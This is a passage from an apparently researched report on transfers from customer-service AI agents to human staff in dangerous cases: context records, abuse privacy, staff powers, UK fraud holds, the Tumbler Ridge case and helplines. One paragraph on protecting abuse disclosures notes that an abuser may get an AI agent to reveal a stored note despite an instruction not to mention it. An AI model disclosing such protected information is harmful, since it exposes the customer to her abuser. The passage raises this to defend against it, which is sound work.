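Some customers won't repeat the disclosure. The man cancelling his phone contract made one remark about the weekend, perhaps to see how the company would respond. If a stranger then joins and asks "How can I help you today?", the man can just say he wants to cancel his contract.

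It is less clear how much psychological harm retelling does. Most complaints from ordinary customer service are about annoyance, like that of the customer who had to start again whenever a worker's shift ended. Claims that repeated disclosure retraumatises victims of abuse seem to rest mainly on reports from victims and support services, and no controlled study seems to have measured the effect of one more retelling to a contact centre. Retelling isn't always harmful either. Prolonged exposure, an established treatment for post-traumatic stress, has patients recount the trauma many times, but with a therapist they have agreed to work with. A customer who has to explain her marriage to a third stranger in an hour has no such support. This will probably distress her and may make her give up, but lasting damage is unproven. The lost time and lost facts are reason enough to pass on the case properly.

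### What the record should contain

Published lists of what to pass on are mostly written for cases where the AI agent has failed at a task. Xu would send the chat log, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task, and an explanation of what triggered the handoff. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) includes a prompt for summarising service chats, which lists the customer's issue, identity checks, exact names and amounts, commitments, deadlines and current status. Both lists would work well for a lost parcel, but neither has a field for danger or for how the company can safely contact the customer.

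A context record for a safety handoff needs at least these fields:

| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Danger | The customer's exact words, with the time of each message |
| Reason for transfer | The trigger and the suspected risk category, marked as a suspicion unless the customer has confirmed it |
| What the AI agent said and did | Advice, identity checks, account changes and any messages sent |
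| Promises | What the customer now expects, and how soon |
| Safe contact | Which channels the customer has approved or ruled out, and what to do if the chat drops |
| Next step | One suggested action, which the worker may reject |
| Unknown | Important questions that the AI agent hasn't asked |

The customer's exact words matter because a paraphrase usually makes them milder. The prompt in *Can Small Language Models* specifies a "neutral and professional" style, which could easily turn "he goes through the call list" into "privacy concerns". The prompt also rules out speculation and anything the customer didn't state explicitly. That is a good rule for account numbers, but it would leave out the AI agent's suspicion that the woman on the family plan is being abused, because she never uses the word "abuse". The record should include that suspicion, labeled as such.

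The worker needs to know what the AI agent said because she may have to correct it. If it told the customer with the faulty inhaler to rest and see how he felt in an hour, he may be following that advice when she joins.

Staff also need to know whether the customer answered "no" or was never asked. If the record has no entry about whether someone is with the customer, a busy worker may assume the customer is alone.

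### The same case as a poor and a good record

Suppose that the woman tells her phone company's AI agent that she wants her number off the account she shares with her husband. She mentions that he goes through the call list every month and asks the company not to send a letter to the house. The AI agent checks her identity, explains how to remove a number, prepares the request and offers her a person. She accepts. A poor summary might read:

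> A verified customer wants to remove her line from a shared account. She has privacy concerns and prefers paperless contact. I have explained the removal process, and the request is ready. The next step is to submit it and send the usual confirmation.

It is short and mostly accurate, but it leaves out her husband, and the preference for paperless contact is made up. She ruled out a letter but never said that email was safe. An efficient worker would submit the request within a minute, and the system would email a confirmation to an address that her husband may well read.

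A good record of the same conversation might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Danger | 14:09: "he goes through the call list every month". 14:10: "please don't send a letter to the house". |
| Reason for transfer | Possible domestic abuse. This is a suspicion; she has not said so. She accepted the offer of a person. |
| What the AI agent said and did | Checked her identity. Explained how to remove a number. Prepared the request but did not submit it. Sent no emails or texts. |
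| Promises | Told her that a person would join this chat and that no letter would go out. |
| Safe contact | This chat only. If it drops, do not ring, text, email or write. |
| Next step | Suggestion: ask whether this is a good time to talk, then check which automatic notices the change would trigger. |
| Unknown | Whether he is with her or can see this chat. Who holds the account. Which address gets the notices. |

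The instruction about a dropped chat has to be specific to the case, because the suicide protocol calls for the opposite.

### Transcript, summary or both

A company could avoid summary errors by giving staff only the transcript. But a 600-word chat takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, while the record above takes about 40 seconds. If staff read every transcript in full before replying, the queue grows just as it does when customers repeat themselves, and each customer gets no reply while staff read.

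A summary alone is quick to read, but the worker can't check it. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines a similar trade-off when one AI program takes over another's unfinished coding task. A program that received the full log had a lot to read at the start but often had less to explore later. One that received only the code had less to read at first, but then had to repeat tests and work out again what its predecessor's changes were meant to do. With one family of models, successors given short notes solved a slightly smaller share of the unfinished tasks. *Handoff Debt* warns that notes can do harm when they omit crucial evidence or when the successor relies on them too heavily. People may behave differently, but a worker handling three chats at once has the same reasons to rely on a tidy summary.

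Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022), in *Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover*, studied what operators write down when they hand a conversation to each other. In each conversation, two operators took turns talking to the same user through an avatar, swapping about every two minutes and passing on handwritten notes. The researchers gave no instructions about the notes. Over 60 conversations, the operators mostly wrote down questions and their answers, joined by arrows. When planning a trip or selling a vacuum cleaner, they also used labelled entries, such as the customer's budget. Their notes on a ten-minute travel consultation averaged 58 words, compared with about 2,100 words spoken by the operators and user. The study had only four operators, and losing a detail could have done little harm.

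Later Japanese work suggests that a summary should be written as a dialogue. Yamashita and Higashinaka, in *How the Type of Dialogue Summary Affects Handover* (in Japanese), compared prose, keywords and a shortened dialogue, and found the shortened dialogue useful for taking over a conversation. Yamashita, Mochizuki and colleagues, in *Testing Dialogue-Format Summaries for Handover* (in Japanese), found that this format suited operators with a high workload. An earlier experiment by Yamashita and Higashinaka found that the last lines of the conversation helped the new operator most.

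Nobody seems to have settled which handover format is best when the customer is in danger. Uchiyama and Inaba (2025), in *Dialogue Summaries for Handover in Text Counselling* (in Japanese), write that there is not enough research on the best format for an AI counsellor to use when passing a client with a serious problem to a human. They propose a shortened dialogue that includes the final messages.

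The best choice for now is probably to give the worker both a short record and the full transcript. She first sees the record and the last few messages word for word. The full transcript is one click away, and each quotation in the record links to its place there. She can then greet the customer within seconds and look up the rest as she needs it.

### Omissions and invented details

The poor summary above contains both kinds of error. Invented details are easier to catch than omissions, because the customer may object when the worker mentions them, while an omission leaves nothing for either of them to notice.

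Small error rates add up across a record. Suppose that a record contains eight facts that matter and that an AI summary gets each of them right 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78,

so more than one record in five would contain at least one serious error. The 97% is invented, and no published error rate for summaries of safety handoffs seems to exist. A company would have to measure its own by comparing a sample of records with their transcripts.

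A company also has to choose carefully what to measure. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) includes a test of whether a summary opens with the customer's issue and covers what the customer has already done and important details such as allergies. This test assesses only completeness, so evaluators must ignore wrong names, dates and numbers. Scoring completeness and accuracy separately makes sense, but a company that looked only at the completeness score could give full marks to a record with the wrong phone number, which in the woman's case could be her husband's.

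The software can copy part of the record from its logs, including which identity checks the customer passed, which changes the AI agent made and which emails went out. A simple program can confirm that every quotation appears word for word in the transcript. To reduce omissions, the software can always include the message that set off the alarm. The language model then writes only the reason, the suggested step and the open questions, where a worker can more easily correct an error.

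### Whether the receiving person has understood

Context helps only if the worker takes it in. Poser's *Hybrid Service Delivery* (2023) reprints an early study of this problem, *Don't Throw It Over the Fence!* (2022), which he wrote with Hackbarth and Bittner. They interviewed six people with experience of service chats and then designed a screen for staff who take over from a chatbot. The screen had three boxes, for the customer, the case and the product, each with a button for more detail. Ten people with service experience then used it to help a simulated customer whose laptop battery wouldn't charge.

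All ten participants proposed a suitable solution, but eight repeated questions the chatbot had already asked the customer. Four of them repeated one of its four questions, and the other four repeated two. This was partly because of the layout, which put the chatbot's earlier suggestions behind a button. Most participants opened the details only after sending their first message to the customer, and nine of the ten said the suggestions should have been visible immediately.

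The study had no comparison group without the screen, so it can't show how many repeated questions the screen prevented. It suggests that a worker may not see information behind a button until after she sends her first message, when it may be too late. A safety handoff should therefore display the danger and the limits on contact as soon as the chat opens.

The study also timed the first replies. Half the participants sent a greeting after 33 seconds on average and turned to the problem about 30 seconds later. The others took 86 seconds to send one message that did both. The early greeting is better for a customer in danger, because 86 seconds of silence may make them leave.

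Three leading products pass context to the worker, but Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, found no documented test of whether the worker understands it. Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole history in the same email thread. Zhu, Lu and Ding read product pages and ran no experiment, so a company that uses one of these products may have added its own check.

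Zhu and colleagues propose that the receiving team should show its understanding before anyone relies on the handover, for example by applying what it has learned and naming any open questions. They concede that this takes time, and that repeating the facts correctly doesn't prove full understanding.

### What hospitals do

Hospitals have a well-known handover method, I-PASS, that includes such a check. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the clinician taking over restates the case, and the one leaving can correct any mistakes.

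Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced I-PASS in nine programmes for training doctors in the United States and Canada, and compared results before and after. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable injuries from medical care) fell by 30%. Those are large effects on real harm, which customer service research hardly ever measures. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements at the same time. The hospitals also introduced the method as part of a package, so the result doesn't show how much the final restatement contributed.

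Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 written handoffs. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of the nine features they tracked had improved, but they found no significant difference in readmissions or several complications. Many things besides a handoff affect whether a surgical patient returns to hospital, so a real benefit could have been too small to detect.

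It can also be hard to keep staff using the method. *Addition of CORES* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A contact centre could apply this by building the fields into its software, so staff needn't remember them.

I-PASS applies only partly to AI handoffs. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that even its use by more experienced doctors and in other settings needs further study. Hospital handoffs happen at planned times between clinicians who share a vocabulary. A contact centre worker, who may have had half a day of training, takes over from software in the middle of a conversation while the customer waits.

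The biggest difference is in the last step, because a restatement is useful only if someone can correct it. The AI agent could check the worker's restatement against its own record, but it would miss its own misunderstandings, which only the customer can correct.

### Confirming the facts without restarting the story

The worker should therefore confirm the one or two facts her next action depends on, with questions that take a few words to answer. She might ask the pensioner whether the payment is still waiting for confirmation, or the customer with the inhaler whether he is still struggling to breathe. With the woman on the shared account, the worker shouldn't mention the disclosure at first, because the husband may be holding the phone.

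In that last conversation, trying to reassure the customer with "I've read what you told us about your husband" could put her in danger. A safer opening is "Hello, I can help with your plan. Is this a good time to chat?" Once it is safe to talk, the worker can tell her she doesn't need to explain everything again.

The record lets customers choose how much to repeat. Some will still want to tell the whole story, and a worker shouldn't stop them just because she has the record.

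### Sparing the customer next time

The woman may need to contact the company again next week, when the worker who helped her is off duty. Australia has rules in two industries to save customers like her from repeating their story. Since May 2023, the National Energy Retail Rules, which apply in several states, have required energy retailers to have a secure process so that customers affected by family violence don't have to disclose it repeatedly. Retailers must also take account of how these customers want to be contacted, and must not share their information with anyone else, including a joint account holder, without their consent. In 2025 the telecoms regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, introduced a standard on domestic, family and sexual violence with similar aims for phone and internet companies.

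These duties conflict. To spare the customer another explanation, the company has to store something about the abuse, and anything it stores could reach the abuser.

Consent can settle part of this. During the handoff, the AI agent can tell the woman that it will pass on what she has written so that she needn't repeat it. Once it is safe to talk, the worker should ask separately whether the company may keep a note afterwards, and explain who will be able to read it. If she refuses, the company can still keep an instruction not to write or phone, without the reason. She should also be able to change her mind later.

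### When the abuser reads the record

The husband could see the disclosure by opening the chat history in an app he shares with his wife, or by logging in as her with her password. He could also call as the account holder and ask what the notes say, or request a copy of everything the company holds on the account. The last two are much harder if the company stores the record under the woman's own profile instead of the shared account. The company should also ask her whether to remove the chat from her phone, since she knows whether he would notice a gap.

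AI agents create another risk, because many companies give them notes from past conversations so that they can pick up where the customer left off. If the husband is logged in as his wife, an AI agent might ask him whether the situation at home has improved. Telling the agent never to mention the note is weak protection, because he may be able to get the agent to reveal it. The agent shouldn't receive the disclosure at all in ordinary chats. The software can enforce the restrictions itself by blocking letters to the house and sending any request about her number to a specialist.

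Most staff don't need the details either. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving different audiences different views of the same evidence, each with its limits made clear. Billing staff might see only that they must not write to her or phone her and that a specialist handles changes, while the specialist sees the woman's own words. The restriction should look like the one for any customer who asks for extra security. If it has a separate label, a worker could give her away by reading it out to her husband.

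Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, every accepted message goes into a log that participants can add to but not change. This would help an investigator find out what the AI agent had told a customer before she came to harm. But if the log also contains her disclosure, the company can't honour a later request to delete it. It would be safer to keep her disclosure in a separate, restricted file and to log only that the file exists, who opened it and when.

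## Authority: what the receiving person is allowed to do

A worker who takes over a pensioner's chat may receive an excellent record, including the message about a caller from "the security team" and the £9,000 payment awaiting confirmation. But if she has no button for holding the payment, she can only argue with a customer whom the fraudster has told not to trust her.

Authority is easiest to check as a list of concrete powers. In a dangerous case, contact-centre staff are most likely to need the power to:

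- hold or stop a payment
- lock an account or a card
- keep a service connected, such as a phone line or an electricity supply
- suspend debt collection
- reverse something the AI agent decided or did
- stop automatic letters, emails and texts
- call the emergency services
- depart from the script, including any time limit on the conversation

A worker has one of these powers only if company policy permits the step, the software lets her take it, and the law doesn't forbid it. Policy and software can easily conflict. For example, a policy may let anyone suspend debt collection for a customer in distress, while the software lets only team leaders change the account's status. A manager can find such gaps in an afternoon by asking an ordinary worker to try each step on a test account.

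Each risk category has one or two powers without which the transfer achieves little.

| Risk category | Essential powers | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Call the emergency services; depart from the script | Nobody sends help after an overdose, or the worker has to end the chat too soon |
| Domestic abuse | Stop automatic messages; keep a service connected | The husband reads the confirmation, or cancels his wife's line |
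| Fraud in progress | Hold a payment; lock an account | The money leaves while the worker is still explaining the danger |
| Medical emergency | Call the emergency services | A customer who can't ring for himself gets no ambulance |

The other two powers can remove a cause of the danger. Suppose a customer writes that he can't go on because the AI agent has rejected his payment plan and debt collectors call him every day. A kind worker who can neither reverse the rejection nor stop the calls has to leave him with the same problem.

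### Levitin's objection

In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require companies with automated customer service to let people reach a human. According to the National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that staff who must follow a script or lack authority will solve customers' problems, and he warns that the cost of complying may raise prices.

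HotNews.ro's *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?”* (in Romanian) retells a complaint that supports him. A US bank customer disputed a transaction by chat, and an agent promised to open the dispute and credit the account provisionally within 48 hours, but nothing happened. A second agent admitted that the first hadn't opened the dispute, then made the same promise. By the third agent, the customer was sure that this one would fail too, and wrote that there was no way to reach anyone who could fix the problem.

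The opinion piece *It's not just you. Being a consumer really has become hellacious* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) blames cost-cutting companies for taking decisions away from front-line staff, but gives no figures for how many workers have lost that authority.

Supporters of the New York rule are worried about an earlier failure, in which customers never reach a worker. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, quotes Samuel Levine, who runs the city department behind the proposal, as saying that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints". A worker's authority doesn't help a customer who can't get past the chatbot.

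Both sides are right, because access and authority are separate steps, and a company that fixes only one still loses customers at the other. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* asks for both access and a person "with the authority to make a decision".

Even a worker with few formal powers may be able to help a little. Embedded's *There is no honor fighting with a customer service bot* recounts how its writer got a late fee after a boat accident held up traffic, and the chatbot had no way to take the accident into account. The piece argues that a human can clarify and compromise even under company rules.

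Levitin's objection is about ordinary customer service, and it applies to some dangers more than others. Calling an ambulance costs a company almost nothing, so the company has little reason to stop even its most junior staff from doing it. The objection is strongest for fraud, debt and disconnection, where protecting the customer costs money or blocks something the customer has asked for.

### How UK banks stop a payment

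A bank normally has to carry out a payment that its customer has clearly authorised, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in *Philipp v Barclays Bank*. The money also has to arrive by the end of the next business day. These duties left staff little time to talk to a customer who was acting on a fraudster's instructions.

Since October 2024, an amendment to the UK's payment regulations has let banks delay a suspicious domestic payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. A worker's vague unease isn't enough, which is another reason for the context record to quote the pensioner's exact words. The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. Unless the law forbids it, the bank must tell the customer about the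 delay, the reason for it, and what it needs from them. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

Bank staff can also call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. According to MoneyAge's *Banking protocol stops £25m being lost to fraud*, it started as a London pilot in October 2016, and all 45 UK police forces were using it by March 2018. The organisers trained police call handlers as well as branch staff, so whoever answers the emergency call knows why a cashier is ringing about a customer's withdrawal.

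UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* describes a case from April 2025. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both men in it on suspicion of fraud.

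The scheme's results come from UK Finance, which represents the banks. FF News' *Banking Protocol prevents £25m in fraud and leads to 197 arrests* gives the early figures. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows.

| | Launch to 2018 | 2025 alone | Launch to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3,682 | 12,034 | over 81,000 |
| Arrests | 197 | 136 | 1,662 |
| Fraud prevented | £24.7m | £58.8m | £433m |
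| Prevented per call | about £6,700 | about £4,900 | about £5,300 |
| Calls per arrest | 19 | 88 | 49 |

Staff now call the police far more often, but each call leads to fewer arrests and saves less money. More of the calls may be false alarms, or more fraudsters may now work remotely, leaving nobody at the branch to arrest. UK Finance reports that two thirds of scams in which the victim makes the payment begin online and another 17% begin by phone or text. The totals don't show how many calls concerned legitimate payments, so they can't settle which explanation is right. They may also overstate the benefit, since some customers whom staff stop in a branch could go home and pay by app.

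The scheme is also small relative to the problem. According to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, it stopped £54.7m that year, while victims of these scams lost £459.7m. The Banking Protocol trains branch teams, who can see that a customer is frightened or that a van is waiting outside. A bank that moves customers from branches to chat with an AI agent would have to give its chat staff the same direct route to the police that branch staff have.

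### What a wrong intervention costs

If staff hold a legitimate payment, the customer can lose a flat, a builder or a business deal. A police officer who arrives to question a man about his own savings may frighten or humiliate him. Nobody seems to have measured these harms well, but a rough calculation shows why each power needs its own threshold.

Suppose stopping a fraud saves £5,000, close to the scheme's average per call, and wrongly holding a payment costs an honest customer £100 on average, including rare serious losses. Holds then do more good than harm if more than about one in 51 stops a fraud (100 ÷ 5,100 ≈ 2%). If a needless police visit costs £500, including the officers' time, visits are worthwhile only if more than one in 11 stops a fraud (500 ÷ 5,500 ≈ 9%). Staff should therefore be quicker to hold a payment than to call the police, unless the suspected fraudster is nearby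 or the customer is in physical danger.

The bank's incentives don't match these costs. In the UK, the sending and receiving banks split the cost of reimbursing most victims, and UK Finance says customers got back 88% of eligible losses in the scheme's first year. A bank therefore saves its own money when it stops a domestic fraud, while the honest customer bears most of the inconvenience of a wrong hold. The incentive is too weak for international payments. According to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, the reimbursement rules don't cover these payments, so the victim usually bears the loss. Losses on them nearly doubled from £25.9m in 2023 to £49.9m in 2024. If a bank based its staff's powers on its own losses, staff would have the least power over the payments that customers are least likely to recover.

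Holding legitimate payments also makes later holds less effective. A customer whose bank has wrongly stopped three of her payments learns to have an explanation ready, which is what a fraudster would coach her to do.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Eight months earlier, staff at OpenAI had reviewed her ChatGPT account. ChatGPT isn't a customer service agent, and this was a behind-the-scenes review rather than a live transfer, since nobody joined her conversation.

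OpenAI says its abuse-detection systems identified Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, The Standard reports. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account. It has since acknowledged that she got around the ban with a second one, CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports.

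The company says the account didn't meet its threshold for a referral to the police, but news reports give two versions of that threshold. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* quotes "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", while The Standard quotes a "credible or imminent plan". A believable threat with no date would meet only the second version, which has "or" where the first has "and". Reviewers who remember the rule differently could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same messages.

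OpenAI has also defended a high threshold for referring users to police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents victims' families, cites a company statement that referring users too often could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. The concern is reasonable, since many people write violent fiction or vent to a chatbot, and most of them will never hurt anyone.

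Several important points are in dispute or unknown:

- *What the reviewers wanted.* Cia Edmonds, whose daughter survived with severe injuries, says that 12 employees advocated contacting the authorities. The news reports say that about a dozen took part in the debate and that some of them urged it. A claim that she filed in British Columbia and later dropped in favour of a Californian one alleged that staff asked leadership to inform the police and that leadership refused, according to Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family pursuing civil claims*.
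- *What the messages said.* The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to show them to officials, so outsiders can't judge whether they met either version of the threshold.
- *Whether a referral would have helped.* British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, claiming that "one telephone call" could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, Israel National News reports. A referral would have given them new information, and nobody knows what they would have done with it.

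If the reporting is accurate, the first three steps of the chain worked: the software flagged the messages, people read them, and some of those people thought the danger was real. The decision then went to managers who had the power to call the police and chose not to. The case therefore concerns both who may call the police and the rule for when to call. Giving the reviewers that power would have changed little if they had faithfully applied the stricter threshold, but a lower threshold could have changed the outcome even with the same managers deciding.

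The Royal Canadian Mounted Police has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government says company representatives met its officials the day after the attack but did not mention the account. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not notifying the police. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" and had already called for a national threshold. Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety protocols that month. In July, the police investigation was still open and a coroner's inquest had yet to be held, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains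 counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*.

### Who has to approve the step

A company can authorize the receiving person's actions in advance, require a supervisor to approve them within a time limit, or review them after the person has acted.

Staff can act fastest when their powers are approved in advance. Pre-approval suits steps that are urgent and easy to undo, such as holding a payment for an hour, locking a card or pausing debt collection for a week. Calling an ambulance isn't easy to undo, but it should also be pre-approved because the customer may not survive the wait.

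Supervisor approval suits steps with lasting consequences, such as closing an account or telling the police about a customer who is in no immediate danger. Its weakness is that the supervisor may not answer. Suppose supervisors answer 70% of requests within two minutes, and approve 90% of the justified requests they answer and 20% of the unjustified ones. The result depends heavily on what happens to the other 30%, which get no answer in that time.

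| If nobody answers in two minutes | Justified steps that go ahead | Unjustified steps that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The request fails | 63% | 14% |
| The step goes ahead | 93% | 44% |

For a one-hour hold on a payment, 44% is tolerable but 63% is not. The first row is safer for permanently closing an account. A time limit without a stated default is the worst arrangement, because the worker has to guess which row applies while the customer waits.

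A second worker's agreement can sometimes replace the supervisor's approval. Suppose 12 reviewers judge a case independently, and each has a 2% chance of wanting to report a harmless user to the police. If any one of them can make the report, the chance of a wrong report is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. If two have to agree, it falls to about 2%. If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of recognising a real threat, the chance that at least two of them want to report it is still 98%. Real reviewers discuss cases and influence each other, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, a rule that lets any two reviewers make a referral would prevent one nervous person from causing a needless police visit or one cautious manager from blocking a necessary one.

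Reviewing cases afterward discourages staff from misusing their pre-approved powers. Reviewers should see only what the worker knew at the time, because a hold on a legitimate payment looks foolish once the reviewer knows the builder was real. They also need to examine cases in which the worker did nothing. If a company reviews only holds, a worker can avoid criticism by never placing one.

### Outsourced staff, privacy and the police

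Many companies pay a contractor to answer their customers. The contractor's staff often have access to fewer screens than the company's own staff, and their contract may penalise long calls or generous refunds. They may also be in another country, so a worker in Manila who dials 911 for a customer in Ohio reaches the Philippine emergency service. The company therefore has to write the powers these staff need into the contract, set the software permissions to match, and provide a phone number they can call for anything they can't do themselves, staffed whenever the AI agent is running. It should also exempt safety handoffs from the contract's penalties so that the contractor doesn't lose money when its staff use these powers.

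Workers who are allowed to call for help may hesitate because they think privacy law forbids sharing a customer's details. UK data protection law allows a company to share personal information when someone's life is at risk, and the company needs to tell staff this before an emergency. Staff should share what the responder needs, such as the customer's location, the danger and the safest way to make contact. An ambulance crew doesn't need the customer's payment history or the full chat.

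Companies can also receive information about customers, as in a UK scheme where police tell banks about customers who are especially vulnerable to fraud. UK Finance counts 741 such notices in 2025, with 32 of 45 police forces taking part. A notice could give a bank worker firmer grounds for holding a payment, but it also labels the customer as vulnerable, possibly without their consent.

A customer may not want the police. Where there is no immediate danger, the worker should tell the customer what she is considering and ask what would help. If customers come to expect that any dark remark will bring the police, some will stop making such remarks, and the company will lose its only warning. The worker therefore needs the authority to decide against calling the police, and if she follows the protocol in doing so, she needs the same protection as a worker who calls.

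### Fraudsters who ask for a human

The powers that let staff help customers also attract fraudsters. A fraudster who can't get an AI agent to reset a password may ask for a person, or pretend to be distressed to trigger a safety handoff, because he expects a sympathetic worker to skip the checks.

Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, alleged something similar in a 2025 lawsuit. It said hackers had phoned the help desk that the outsourcing firm Cognizant ran for Clorox employees, asked for new passwords and got them without proving who they were. Clorox puts the damage from the 2023 attack at about $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services. The callers were posing as employees rather than customers, but a contact centre has the same weakness.

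The best defence is to separate powers that freeze things from powers that release them. Holding a payment or locking a card usually gains a thief nothing, so staff can do either on modest evidence. Raising a limit, resetting a password, changing an address or revealing where a SIM card went can give a thief the whole account. Staff should always complete the full identity checks before taking these steps, even in a safety handoff and however upset the customer seems.

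The separation isn't perfect, because an abuser can also use a freeze. The husband might report his wife's card as stolen on the day she leaves, to cut off her money. When two people share an account, the worker needs a way to lock one person's access without locking the other's, and the person who loses access needs a quick route to a specialist who can restore it.

### Blame without control

Workers who lack these powers can be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

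One of her cases, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, was itself a handoff. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing instruments, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious errors. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on those errors, even though automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them when those conditions arose.

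A contact-centre worker can end up in a similar position on a smaller scale. The AI agent talks to the pensioner for ten minutes and prepares the transfer. The worker joins with 90 seconds left, asks her supervisor to hold the transfer and gets no answer. The transfer goes through, and the blame that Green warned about may fall on her.

The Tumbler Ridge case has gone differently so far. The province's lawsuit names OpenAI and Altman, and public accounts describe the reviewers mainly as people who wanted to act. They can be described this way only because their disagreement became known, apparently through the press. A company can protect its staff more reliably by having the software record which powers a worker had at the time, what she asked for, who refused, and how long the answer took. An investigator can then see whether she failed to use a power or never had it.

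## Transfers to crisis lines, emergency services and trusted contacts

Some customers need help that a contact centre can't give, such as an ambulance or a counsellor who can talk for hours. The person who takes over then works for another organisation, or is a friend or relative of the customer. The company doesn't control that person's queue or training, and it often never learns what happened next.

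A company can bring in outside help by four routes.

| Route | Who has to act | What the outsider knows at the start | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | The customer | Nothing | The customer never calls |
| Connect the customer directly | A worker, who stays until someone answers | What the worker says in the introduction | A long queue |
| Call the emergency services | A worker or colleague | The location and the danger | A wrong address, or police whom nobody needed |
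| Alert a person the customer chose earlier | The company, then that person | That there is a concern | The alert comes late, or goes unread |

The company stays responsible for the conversation until someone outside the company is dealing with the customer, even if it has displayed a phone number or sent an alert.

The service also has to fit the danger. A suicide line can't treat an asthma attack or stop a payment. If a customer tells a shop's AI agent about a bank fraud in progress, the useful contact is the customer's own bank. Most UK banks can be reached by dialling 159.

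### Showing a helpline number

Giving customers a phone number costs the company almost nothing, but it leaves customers with nearly all the work. They have to leave the chat, dial, wait, and repeat to a stranger what they just told the AI agent.

According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the chatbot shows a small message such as "Help is available" when OpenAI's systems detect signs of distress. ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of helplines, supplies services for the user's location, and the user can contact one with a click. OpenAI passes on nothing from the conversation, and the counsellor can't see the user's account. This cold transfer protects the user's privacy, but the user has to explain their situation again. If the line is busy, OpenAI advises users to keep trying, and to try text or chat while they wait.

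ChatGPT doesn't always offer a crisis hotline when it should. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests of the version for 13- to 17-year-olds, in which three psychiatrists picked out 201 messages that called for a crisis resource. According to Raj's *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the teen version launched in August to 23% afterwards. The share that offered either a hotline or a referral to a doctor or other medical help fell only from 77% to 74%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen settings may not have caused the drop.

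Few people seem to contact a helpline after seeing its number. None of the 53 people whom Ajmani and Nguyen surveyed reported doing so, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. This doesn't show that nobody ever does, since more than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline and only four described active suicidal thoughts when they opened the chat. Even if all 53 had seen a number, and 5% of people who see one contact the helpline, a survey of this size would find nobody who had done so about one time in 15.

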